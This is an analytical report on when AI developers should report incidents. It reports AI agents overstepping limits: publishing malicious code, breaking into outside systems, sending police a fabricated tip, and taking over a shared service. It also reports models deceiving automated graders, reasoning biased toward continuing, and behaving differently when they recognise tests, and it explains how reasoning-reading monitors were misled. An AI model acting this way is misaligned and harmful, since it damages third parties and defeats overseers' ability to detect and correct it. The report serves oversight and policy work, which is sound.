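Asking whether the behavior recurs on replay can shift the probability further, for so little work, than any other question. But two more replays that show the behavior can change the answer from "almost certainly an accident" to "almost certainly a tendency", so an engineer who has seen it recur only once or twice should run more. Even the 1% rate isn't harmless, because a model that customers use a million times a day in such situations would open 10,000 password files a day.

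Replays are more informative when testers change the evidence the model sees. Anthropic did this with three of its incidents, and each produced a different result.

- **Claude Mythos 5** had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while stating repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became readier to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop.
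- **An internal research model** had broken into other organisations' systems and then stopped when it realised they were real. That looked reassuring, but in most replays it kept going, so the original stop may have been luck.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented most of the damage.

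A single transcript would have led an assessor to worry least about the internal model, which stopped of its own accord.

Repeated runs of the same test can serve as unplanned replays. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43, a rate of 21%. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, nine in 43 would be consistent with a true rate between about 10% and 36%, far too high for an accident. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Even so, a single stray run can't easily explain the whole pattern.

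The main weakness of a replay is that the model may recognise it. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. AISI (2026) reports that newer Claude models also attacked less in its replays, and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

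A clean replay is much weaker evidence if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model with a tendency to open the file does so in only 3% of the replays it recognises, instead of 30%. Twenty clean replays would then lower the engineer's probability that the model has this tendency from 10% to about 6%, instead of to 0.01%. Before relying on a clean result, the engineer should check whether the model's reasoning mentions a test, and should make the replay as close to the original as possible.

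Bad behaviour is harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is in a replay. A model that attacks a simulated stranger, sincerely believing the stranger isn't real, has arguably done nothing wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence in simulated versions of AISI's incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for Mythos 5, since its conduct depended so little on whether it called the target real. The defence deserves more consideration for a model like Opus 4.7, whose conduct changed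 when the facts did.

### Whether the stated reasoning fits the actions

Assessors will naturally look for an explanation in the reasoning that most agents write as they work, but that reasoning can be misleading. On 30 July, for example, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning regularly included statements that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September. It now thinks the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue, and accepts that it relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

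Several checks led to the reversal. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. In several places, its reasoning included a statement that the next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Analyses of the model's internal activity supported the same conclusion, but only weakly. The first check needs few resources, and any developer could run it within a day.

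An innocent explanation in the agent's reasoning should therefore lower the probability only a little. Suppose such an explanation appears in 90% of accidents and in half of the episodes that show a tendency. Finding one then lowers the engineer's estimate from 10% to about 6%, while finding none, as with the password file, raises it to about 36%.

Incriminating reasoning deserves more weight than reasoning that excuses the model's behavior, because a model looking for reasons to continue has an obvious use for a false excuse but not for a false confession. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to trick automated graders into thinking they hadn't cheated, and were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning.

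### How often monitors flag harmless transcripts

An automated monitor often finds the transcript, and when dangerous runs are rare, most of the runs it flags can be harmless. The first pass of Anthropic's large search flagged about 1.9% of transcripts. Suppose that one run in 10,000 shows a dangerous tendency, and that a monitor flags 80% of those runs and 2% of harmless ones. A flagged run then has a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. If the monitor flagged only one in 10,000 harmless runs, the chance would be 44%. A developer that doesn't know its monitor's false-alarm rate can't tell how likely a flagged run is to be dangerous.

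Monitors can also fail in the same way as human readers. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on its past incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, but they caught the others. A transcript that one monitor has cleared may therefore still deserve attention if the monitor relied on the model's own account. A monitor that looks only at actions would provide more independent evidence. AISI had no monitor built to watch its evaluation as it ran, and found its incident when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system.

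OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

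This strict standard suits a pause better than a report. A team can restart a paused test the next morning and lose little, so many mistaken pauses are tolerable. The 30-minute decision also creates a dated record that somebody looked at a signal and could not explain it, and that date would be a useful starting point for a reporting deadline.

### Three clocks

Hoefer argues that the police tip involved at least three clocks, which start when the event happens, when the developer detects it, and when the developer understands it. The model sent the tip late on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine or ten days after that. News reports date this notice to 7 October, but Anthropic says it was 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete".

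Neither the California nor the New York law covered this episode. Their time limits still show how much depends on the starting point.

| Clock starts at | Date | A 72-hour limit ends | A 15-day limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 18 July | 21 July | 2 August |
| Detection | 28 September | 1 October | 13 October |
| Understanding | 8 October | 11 October | 23 October |

Anthropic's notice would have met a 15-day limit from detection but missed a 72-hour limit by about a week. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", which is fair from their position, since a false witness statement can mislead detectives as soon as it arrives. In this case, the police had marked the statement as spam and never passed it on.

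Starting the reporting deadline at the event gives developers a strong reason to monitor closely, but it also penalizes those that monitor well and are unlucky. If the deadline instead starts when the developer understands the event, the developer can delay the report by reviewing slowly. Waiting for that understanding would have been unnecessary here, because anyone who read the transcript on 28 September could see that a model had sent the police an invented sighting. The review was needed to find out why, but the police could discard the tip without that explanation.

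Detection is the best starting point for a first report, provided the report also states when the event happened. The authority can then see how long detection took and ask about it. The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic such questions in September about the company's earlier incidents. It asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, a firm involved in the tests, had seen anomalies before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

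The rule must also define what counts as detection. OpenAI's reporting period could have started on 26 May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet, or on 27 June, 5 July or 19 July. A 72-hour limit from 5 July would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the models first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems. The same limit from 19 July would have required one by 22 July, a day after OpenAI went public. Both start dates are defensible unless the rule specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. The consumer product regulator's rule allows at most five days for an employee's information to reach the responsible manager, so it would have started the reporting period around the end of May.

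Once the reporting period starts, a first report can be useful even if it is incomplete. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings the day after it made the connection with Hugging Face. A week later it added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. The signals from May and June appeared in the technical report in late August. Waiting for all of these findings would have kept other companies uninformed for five weeks.

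### Harm or a crossed boundary as the trigger

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's wording supports that conclusion. Nobody died or was injured, and no one took OpenAI's model weights in a way that hurt anyone. The remaining trigger was deception. OpenAI's models did try to deceive automated graders, but the company found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors see. Officials would have had to stretch the text to find that deception had demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have accepted the broader original draft.

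The table compares SB 53's requirement of physical harm with two other possible triggers. The last row describes a minor behaviour that Anthropic disclosed in October.

| Episode | Death or injury | Crossing a stated limit | Uninstructed action that reaches an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Yes, weeks before the break-in | Yes |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | No | Doubtful, since no instruction forbade it | Yes |
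| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Doubtful, since the barrier had already failed | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Yes | Yes |
| Police tip | No | No | Yes |
| Claude gets round a limit in its tool for fetching web pages | No | Yes | Barely |

A trigger based on physical harm would not cover any of these episodes. The public learned about them because the developers and AISI chose to publish, and the trigger's defenders could argue that this was enough, since none of them was a disaster. But voluntary disclosure is uneven. Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says that the model stopped each time.

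A trigger based on crossing a limit works much earlier. It would have covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's shared service, which began on 26 June and which staff discovered on 5 July, days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it has two serious faults. First, models constantly get round small restrictions, for example by finding another way to open a web page, so authorities would receive far more reports than they want. Second, the developer writes the limits. The police tip would not require a report because Anthropic's instructions didn't mention forms, and a developer that wanted fewer reportable events could forbid less. The federal guidance partly addresses these faults by counting implicit limits and requiring that the agent's actions be significant, although developers will disagree about what was implicit.

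Contact with outsiders is easier to establish, and it covers all five main episodes. But a trigger based on contact alone would have missed the takeover of the shared service, which was the best warning anyone had. A workable trigger would therefore cover uninstructed actions that either affect an outsider or give an agent administrator-level control of a system it was not supposed to control. It would not cover the web-page trick, or the password file if the agent only read it. The engineer's replays could still justify a report if the duty to report covers evidence of a dangerous tendency as well as events.

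OpenAI's voluntary approach is broader than any of these. In September it disclosed six more episodes of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. That category would include an episode that harmed nobody and broke no rule, so it is useful for learning about new kinds of behaviour. It would make a poor legal trigger, because a company facing a fine could always say that it had expected the behaviour and wasn't concerned.

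## Assessing suspected access to model weights

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer's products keep working. The only sign of the theft may be a few lines in a log, which the thief may have deleted or the developer may never have kept. Investigators also can't replay a connection to a server the way an engineer can replay the scenario behind an odd transcript.

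Theft of weights is also permanent. Stolen weights can't be cancelled like a bank card or reset like a password, and locking an intruder out of the server does nothing about a copy the intruder already has.

Sometimes a developer learns of a leak when a copy of the weights turns up in public. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an unknown account put a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a watermarked version of one of the company's older models, leaked by a customer's employee. But a thief who wants a model for private use won't publish it, so in the more dangerous cases the developer has to judge from its own records whether the weights were taken.

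### What a clean search of the logs proves

Suppose the developer in the third invented case thinks there is a 10% chance that the unknown machine copied the weights. Staff search the logs and find no trace of a transfer. If a theft would leave a trace in the logs 60% of the time, then among 1,000 such cases there are 100 thefts, 40 of which leave no trace. The 900 cases without a theft leave no trace either. Thefts therefore make up 40 of the 940 cases with no trace, so the chance of theft after the search is about 4%.

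In general, if p is the probability of theft before the search and d is the chance that the logs would reveal a theft, the probability after a clean search is

**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

| Chance that the logs would reveal a theft | Clean search, starting from 10% | Clean search, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

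With the loss values used earlier for weight theft, a developer should report a suspected theft if its probability is above about 1%. If the probability is 10% before the logs are searched, the logs would have to reveal about 91% of thefts for a clean search to bring it down to that threshold. If it starts at 2%, the logs that reveal 60% of thefts are good enough.

A 60% chance that monitoring would detect a theft could come from two estimates. Perhaps 75% of thieves would send the weights out over a connection that the developer monitors, and the monitor would notice 80% of those transfers. The other thieves might carry the weights out on a drive, or move them to another machine in the company first.

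It is better to measure how often the logs record a copy of the weights. Staff can copy a dummy file of the same size by several routes and count how many copies appear in the logs. If 12 out of 20 appear, the true detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%. A log search that finds nothing then lowers a 10% probability that someone copied the weights to between 2% and 7%. That whole range is above the 1% threshold, so this developer should report without taking another week to refine the estimate.

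More records help if they are independent. A second clean record with the same 60% chance of revealing a theft would lower the probability from 4.3% to 1.7%, and a third would lower it to 0.7%. But an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to edit all three, in which case three clean records are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Network speed also limits how much data could have been copied. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the connection out of the building carries ten gigabits a second. In the eleven minutes the machine was connected, it could have sent at most about 825 gigabytes, which is less than a full copy. This doesn't rule out theft, because the server may also have held a compressed version a quarter of the size, which would take less than four minutes to send. Or the thief may have moved the full file to a second machine in the building and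 sent it out over the following week, so investigators should check the other machines and the later traffic.

A missing log can't lower suspicion, and it may raise it. Suppose records are missing in 30% of thefts, because thieves delete them, and in 5% of harmless cases. A gap would then raise the probability of theft from 10% to 40%. In the invented case, someone wiped the machine on Monday during routine maintenance. If the maintenance team had set that date weeks earlier, the wipe isn't evidence either way, because it would have happened whether or not there was a theft. If somebody asked for it on Monday morning, investigators should find out who asked and why.

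### Two denials from October 2026

Cathedral, a security startup, announced on 26 October that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. It was testing the systems under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents went in through other companies' software for sales, HR and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the startup never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

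The claim that an intruder never reached the weights is stronger than the claim that nobody has found a trace of it. It requires either very good logs on the servers that hold the weights or a barrier that stolen office credentials can't get past. The claim is plausible here, because Cathedral came in through office software and its draft report, as Chowdhary describes it, lists no weights among the things its agents reached. But Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged "some of" Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had not disclosed all of its testing. Both remarks suggest that Anthropic didn't know the full extent of the intrusion for a time, and a real thief would not have sent a report to help fill the gaps.

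OpenAI worded its denial more cautiously after an employee was arrested over a recording device found in a conference room. It said, "At this time, we have no indications" that the person inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data. Staff had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company traced it to one of its engineers, told the FBI and fired the engineer, whom agents arrested on 9 October. The charge concerns the interception of conversations.

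That accurately describes a search that has found nothing so far. How reassuring the result is depends on how well OpenAI's logs would reveal theft by an employee, which is generally harder to detect than theft by an outsider. Staff may have permission to use sensitive systems, so a theft can look like ordinary work. In the invented case, if the logs would reveal only 20% of insider thefts, a clean search would lower the estimated probability of such a theft from 10% to about 8%.

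Nothing in either public account suggests that anyone took weights. An authority that is told no weights were taken should still ask which systems the company searched, how far back the records go, and what share of test copies the company detected using those records.

### How the GDPR treats a suspected breach

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is most useful here as a precedent for handling suspicion. Since 2018, it has applied to data that somebody may have copied. It protects personal data, so it would not normally cover the theft of model weights. There may be exceptions, because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

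Article 33 of the regulation requires a company to notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, where feasible. If the company takes longer, it must give reasons. It does not have to notify the regulator if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) interpret "aware" as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that only suspects a breach may first investigate for a short period, during which the 72-hour notification period doesn't run, but it must begin investigating promptly. If it is slow and a breach did occur, the regulator can treat the delay as a failure to notify, which carries a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

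A company that is reasonably certain of a breach can't delay notification until it knows how serious the breach is. The law firm Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* quotes separate EDPB guidance that a company need not finish assessing the risk before it notifies. A company therefore gets more time if it is unsure whether a breach happened, but not if it is unsure only about the consequences.

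Weights are a harder case than most personal data, as one of the EDPB's examples shows. A company loses a USB key holding unencrypted customer records and can't discover whether anyone has read them. It must notify anyway, because it is reasonably certain that it has lost control of the data, and the GDPR counts loss as a breach. A developer whose weights may have been copied still has the originals, so it can't identify anything it has lost. It would have to rely on the part of the definition that covers unauthorised "access". The developer would then need to establish only that an outsider got in, without proving that the outsider copied anything.

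The GDPR also keeps the burden of early reporting fairly low. A company can send what it knows and supply the rest in phases. In another example, a company reports a lost USB key, later finds it misplaced on its own premises, and asks the regulator to amend the notification. The EDPB confirms that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

The exemption for low risk mostly covers data that was well encrypted. A company that loses a securely encrypted phone need not notify if it still has the decryption key and another copy of the data. It must reconsider if the key leaks or someone finds a flaw in the encryption. The EDPB also warns that some devices encrypt their contents when switched off but not in standby. Similarly, a developer that loses an encrypted backup of a model's weights could reasonably claim an exemption of this kind, but a server running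 the model normally holds the weights in readable form.

Two other GDPR requirements would be useful in a rule about weights. A company must document every breach, including those it decides not to report, so the regulator can later check its reasons. And a firm that handles data for another company must tell that company about a breach without undue delay, and without first assessing the risk. AI developers often keep weights on a cloud provider's machines, so the only useful logs may belong to the provider. A rule that required only the developer to report would do little good if the provider noticed an intrusion and didn't tell the developer.

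In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 33 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator of a breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to result in a high risk. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree before the change takes effect. The GDPR already uses the high-risk test to decide when a company must tell the people affected. The EDPB says this protects them from "notification fatigue".

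For stolen weights, the proposal's change to the notification threshold would matter more than the extra day. The present law requires a company to notify unless a risk is unlikely, so an uncertain company has to notify. The proposal would require notification only if a high risk is likely, so an uncertain company could stay silent.

### HIPAA's presumption of breach

Under a 2009 interim rule for HIPAA, the US law on health records, a hospital or insurer had to notify people about improper access to their records only if it posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm". The Department of Health and Human Services came to think that some organisations had set this bar higher than it intended, and it replaced the test in 2013. Any access, use or disclosure that the privacy rules don't permit is now presumed to be a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a "low probability"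 that the information has been compromised.

The organisation must consider at least four factors, each of which has a rough equivalent for weights.

| HIPAA's factor | Equivalent question about weights |
|---|---|
| What kind of information it was, and how easily it identifies someone | Which model was it, and would the files be enough to run it? |
| Who used or received it | Was it a known contractor or an unknown machine? |
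| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Do the logs show a transfer, and would they have shown one? |
| How far the organisation has reduced the risk | Has the developer recovered every copy? |

The last factor will rarely help an AI developer. A hospital that faxes a record to the wrong clinic can get a believable promise that the clinic has destroyed it, but a developer can't rely on such a promise from someone who stole its weights. The third factor depends heavily on the logs. The organisation carries the burden of proof, so missing logs count against it, which gives it a good reason to keep logs.

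However, the presumption only covers whether an access that broke the rules compromised the information. In the weights case, the developer doesn't yet know whether the access broke the rules, because the machine may have been running a legitimate backup. The department has also never said what probability counts as low. A developer left with a 4% chance of theft after a clean search might sincerely call that low, although it is four times the reporting threshold in the cost example.

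HIPAA's reporting deadlines are also long. An organisation must tell the people affected by a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the organisation must tell the Department of Health and Human Services at the same time. Otherwise, it can wait until after the end of the year. That may be soon enough for patients who need to watch for fraudulent bills, but it would be far too late to help catch someone moving stolen weights.

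### Investors and critical infrastructure

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies with publicly traded securities to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to make that decision without unreasonable delay. In May 2025 several banking groups petitioned the SEC to repeal the requirement. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an event that might not happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude, which is close to the reasoning behind an expected-cost threshold.

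The SEC's test counts only what matters to investors. The theft of a company's most profitable model would probably qualify, but the theft of an older model that can help people make weapons might not if the company no longer earns much from it. The disclosure is also public, so a thief could learn from it that the company has noticed the theft. The US attorney general can have the disclosure delayed on grounds of national security or public safety.

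The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) uses a "reasonable belief" standard, like New York's RAISE Act. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. This duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. Whether an AI developer must report depends on how the final rule defines covered companies.

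CISA's proposal would let a company do some preliminary analysis before it forms a reasonable belief, but the agency expects this to take hours, not days, and to involve technical staff rather than executives. CIRCIA excludes events that threaten information without actually jeopardising it, so an unexplained connection might fall outside the act even though it could count as a cybersecurity incident under the voluntary federal guidance from October.

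### The same access under each standard

To apply these standards to model weights, the developer has to split its 10% suspicion of theft into two probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the unknown machine belonged to an outsider, and a 50% chance that such an outsider would have copied the weights. If staff confirm that the machine belonged to an outsider, the probability of theft rises to 50%. If they then search logs that would reveal a theft 60% of the time and find nothing, it falls to about 29%.

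The table treats each law as though it covered weights and applied to the developer.

| Standard | Unknown machine, 10% chance of theft | Confirmed outsider, clean logs, 29% chance of theft | Confirmed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Investigate promptly; no notice yet | Notify within 72 hours, since access is enough | Notify within 72 hours |
| GDPR as the Commission proposes to change it | Investigate promptly; no notice yet | Unclear, because a high risk may not be "likely" | Notify within 96 hours if the model is dangerous |
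| HIPAA | Unclear, because the access may have been permitted | Notify within 60 days, since 29% is hardly a "low probability" | Notify within 60 days |
| SEC | Assess whether it is material | Disclose if an investor would care about a 29% chance | Probably disclose, four business days after deciding |
| CIRCIA | No report without a "reasonable belief" | Unclear, because access may not be a substantial loss of confidentiality | Report within 72 hours |
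| Expected cost, with a 1% threshold | Report | Report | Report |

Reporting rules differ most when the developer knows that an outsider gained access but not whether they copied anything. The GDPR and HIPAA both require a notice at that point, because the GDPR treats the access itself as a breach and HIPAA makes the organisation responsible for resolving the doubt. A rule about weights could take either approach, but the GDPR's is simpler to apply, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes "access" in its definition of exfiltration. California's SB 53, by contrast, doesn't require a report about weights until somebody is hurt.

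None of the legal standards clearly requires a report while the machine is still unidentified, but the expected-cost rule does. It would require one even if a search found nothing and lowered the probability to 4%.

### Whether to presume that a thief took the weights

A legislature could go further and presume that an intruder took the weights whenever the logs don't rule it out. The developer would then have to report unless it could prove otherwise.

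Requiring a report in cases of doubt would put the burden on the developer, the only party able to keep the evidence. The developer decides what its servers record, how long it keeps the records and when it wipes a machine. If doubt excused it from reporting, it could avoid ever having to report by keeping poor logs. Under a duty to report when in doubt, the developer could file fewer reports by recording more. HIPAA's history also suggests that organisations tend to be lenient when allowed to judge the harm themselves. Waiting for proof uses up the time when a report could still help.

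However, a presumption of theft can mislead the people who receive the report. An official who reads that a developer's weights are "presumed stolen" may warn allies or restrict the model when the real probability is 4%. No developer can meet a "cannot exclude" standard, because even logs that reveal 99% of thefts leave some doubt. Taken literally, the standard would cover every connection to the server. It might also invite false claims, since anyone can email a developer claiming to have its weights, and the developer would have to report any claim it couldn't disprove. By contrast, in the EDPB's example of a ransom demand, the company becomes aware of a breach only after checking its systems and confirming the attack. A presumption might also make developers less willing to look for intrusions.

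Most of these objections apply to presuming theft whenever there is any doubt. They are much weaker if theft is presumed only after the developer has confirmed an intruder on the server, or has failed to identify the machine behind a connection within a few days. That failure is evidence against a harmless explanation, because the owner of a harmless connection can usually be found.

Tracing the source of a connection can be informative. In the cost example, 20 of the 1,000 alerts are thefts. Suppose that within three days staff can trace 90% of the harmless connections to an employee or a backup job, but never trace a thief's machine. That leaves 98 harmless alerts and 20 thefts unexplained, so the chance that an unexplained alert is a theft rises from 2% to 17%. If the logs also show no sign of theft, the chance is still about 7.5%.

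The next table compares three rules for those alerts, using the earlier costs of $0.2 million for a false alarm and $20 million for a missed theft. For each day a report is delayed, it can prevent $2 million less in losses. As before, the logs reveal 60% of thefts and never show a false trace, and the totals exclude the cost of investigating.

| Rule | Reports | Thefts missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
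| Report every alert at once | 1,000 | 0 | $196 million |
| Report only when the logs show a trace | 12 | 8 | $160 million |
| Report a trace at once, and any other alert still unexplained after three days | 118 | 0 | $68 million |

The limited presumption costs less than half as much as either alternative, but that advantage depends on staff being able to explain harmless connections. If they could trace only half of them in three days, the developer would file 510 reports at a total cost of about $146 million, only slightly less than the cost of waiting for a trace. A developer with poorly documented servers would therefore file many needless reports, which it could reduce by keeping a proper list of its machines.

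In the report, the developer should also estimate the probability of theft, state how much of the relevant traffic its logs cover, and avoid the word "stolen" until someone has established a theft. In the invented case, the developer would file on Wednesday, three days after the connection, and explain that an unidentified machine had reached the weights server for eleven minutes, that the logs don't record how much data left the building, and that someone had since wiped the machine. If an engineer came back from leave on Friday and recognised the machine as an old backup server, the developer could check the claim against its purchase records and withdraw the report.

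## Combining weak signals: lessons from drug safety

If an elderly patient in a drug trial has a heart attack, we may never find out whether the drug caused it. Elderly people have heart attacks anyway, and the ones a drug causes look like the rest. But if people who take the drug have heart attacks clearly more often than similar people who don't take it, the drug is probably causing some of them, even though no doctor can say which. Drug regulators base their reporting rules on this difference between one case and many. AI developers could use some of the same methods on odd test results and transcripts.

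### The rule for drug trials

In the United States, a company that sponsors a trial of an unapproved drug must report certain suspicions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the doctors running the trial. The rule is 21 CFR 312.32, and eCFR's *IND safety reporting* gives its text. (An IND, or investigational new drug application, is what a sponsor files with the FDA to test such a drug on people.) An event needs its own report if it meets three conditions:

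- **Serious:** it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital, disables them or causes a birth defect, or doctors judge it comparably grave.
- **Unexpected:** the sponsor's brochure of known risks doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific version.
- **Suspected:** there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it.

The FDA defines a "reasonable possibility" that a drug caused an event as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship". Gouge notes in *NEW Draft Guidance*, a set of FDA slides, that the agency first proposed a looser definition, covering any event whose relationship to the drug "cannot be ruled out". That definition would have covered nearly every event, and it would also cover nearly every alert about model weights.

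The rule describes three routes by which a sponsor can have enough evidence:

- **One striking case.** A single case is enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.
- **One or more cases of an unusual event.** Drugs don't often cause tendon ruptures, but few people in most trials would rupture a tendon by chance, so one or a few cases can be enough.
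- **A difference in pooled data.** Heart attacks are common among elderly patients, so the sponsor reports them only if they happen more often in the group taking the drug than in a comparison group.

The rarer an event is without the drug, the more each case raises the probability that the drug is responsible.

Sponsors must also report any clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction, and any laboratory or animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people. They must report laboratory findings even if no one has been hurt. This requirement is the closest thing in the rule to a duty to report a worrying capability evaluation.

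A sponsor must report within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. If an unexpected suspected reaction was fatal or life-threatening, it must report within seven days of first receiving the information. The 15-day period starts only when the sponsor makes its determination, but the rule also requires sponsors to review and investigate all safety information promptly. Each report must list the sponsor's earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new reaction in light of them. The sponsor may deny that submitting a report is an admission that the drug was at fault.

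### Too many single cases

The FDA adopted these definitions in 2010, hoping to receive fewer uninformative reports. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA checked whether that had happened by auditing 160 randomly selected reports that the agency's office for cancer and blood diseases had received in 2015. Only 22 of them (14%) were informative.

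*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) notes that more than half of the 160 reports described events that the sponsor had already listed as known risks. Only 38 met all three conditions, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients even without the drug, so a single case is little evidence that the drug was the cause.

With a sample of 160, the true share of informative reports could be between about 9% and 20%. The office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014. If 14% of them were informative, its staff had to find about 2,400 useful reports among about 15,000 others. The number of reports per drug programme rose slightly after the new rule instead of falling.

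Jarow and colleagues blame differences between countries' rules, fear of liability and unclear thresholds for reporting pooled data. A sponsor that leaves out a case may later have to explain why in court, while one that sends a useless report loses very little. Tightening the evidential standard didn't change these incentives. Sponsors also knew how to report a single case, but not how large a difference between two groups had to be before they should report it.

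### When a pooled difference is large enough

The FDA has spent a decade trying to answer that question. The main difficulty is that most trials are blind, meaning neither patients nor staff know who is getting the drug. Someone has to break the blind to compare patients who got the drug with those who didn't, and if the results leak, they can ruin the trial.

A 2015 draft recommended regular unblinded comparisons, generally by a special committee. According to Gouge, companies objected that repeated unblinding put trials at risk, and that comparing many kinds of event many times would produce false positives. The next draft allowed a less intrusive method, in which the sponsor predicts how often each anticipated event will occur and unblinds the data only if the total for all patients substantially exceeds the prediction.

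Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 elderly people and a placebo to another 1,000. The sponsor expects 40 heart attacks in all and decides in advance to unblind the data if there are 50. There are 55. A team kept separate from the people running the trial finds that 35 were in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time.

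Many researchers would call that result not statistically significant, because the usual cut-off is 5%. Gouge says reporting does not require statistical significance, since serious events are often too rare to produce it. The sponsor should also consider whether higher doses cause more events, whether other trials show the same pattern, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether related events, such as minor strokes alongside major ones, have increased too. The sponsor should write down its reasoning. According to the draft, if the FDA later disagrees, it will focus on how the sponsor made its decision.

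The FDA issued the final version of its non-binding guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), in December 2025. According to a Federal Register notice (2025), the final text further reduces the need for unblinding and adds advice for small programmes and rare diseases, where there may never be enough patients for a useful comparison.

### Disproportionality after approval

Once a drug is on sale, there is no placebo group. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected reactions, but the regulator usually doesn't know how many people took the drug without a bad reaction. It can still compare the drug's reports with reports about other drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. The figures below are invented.

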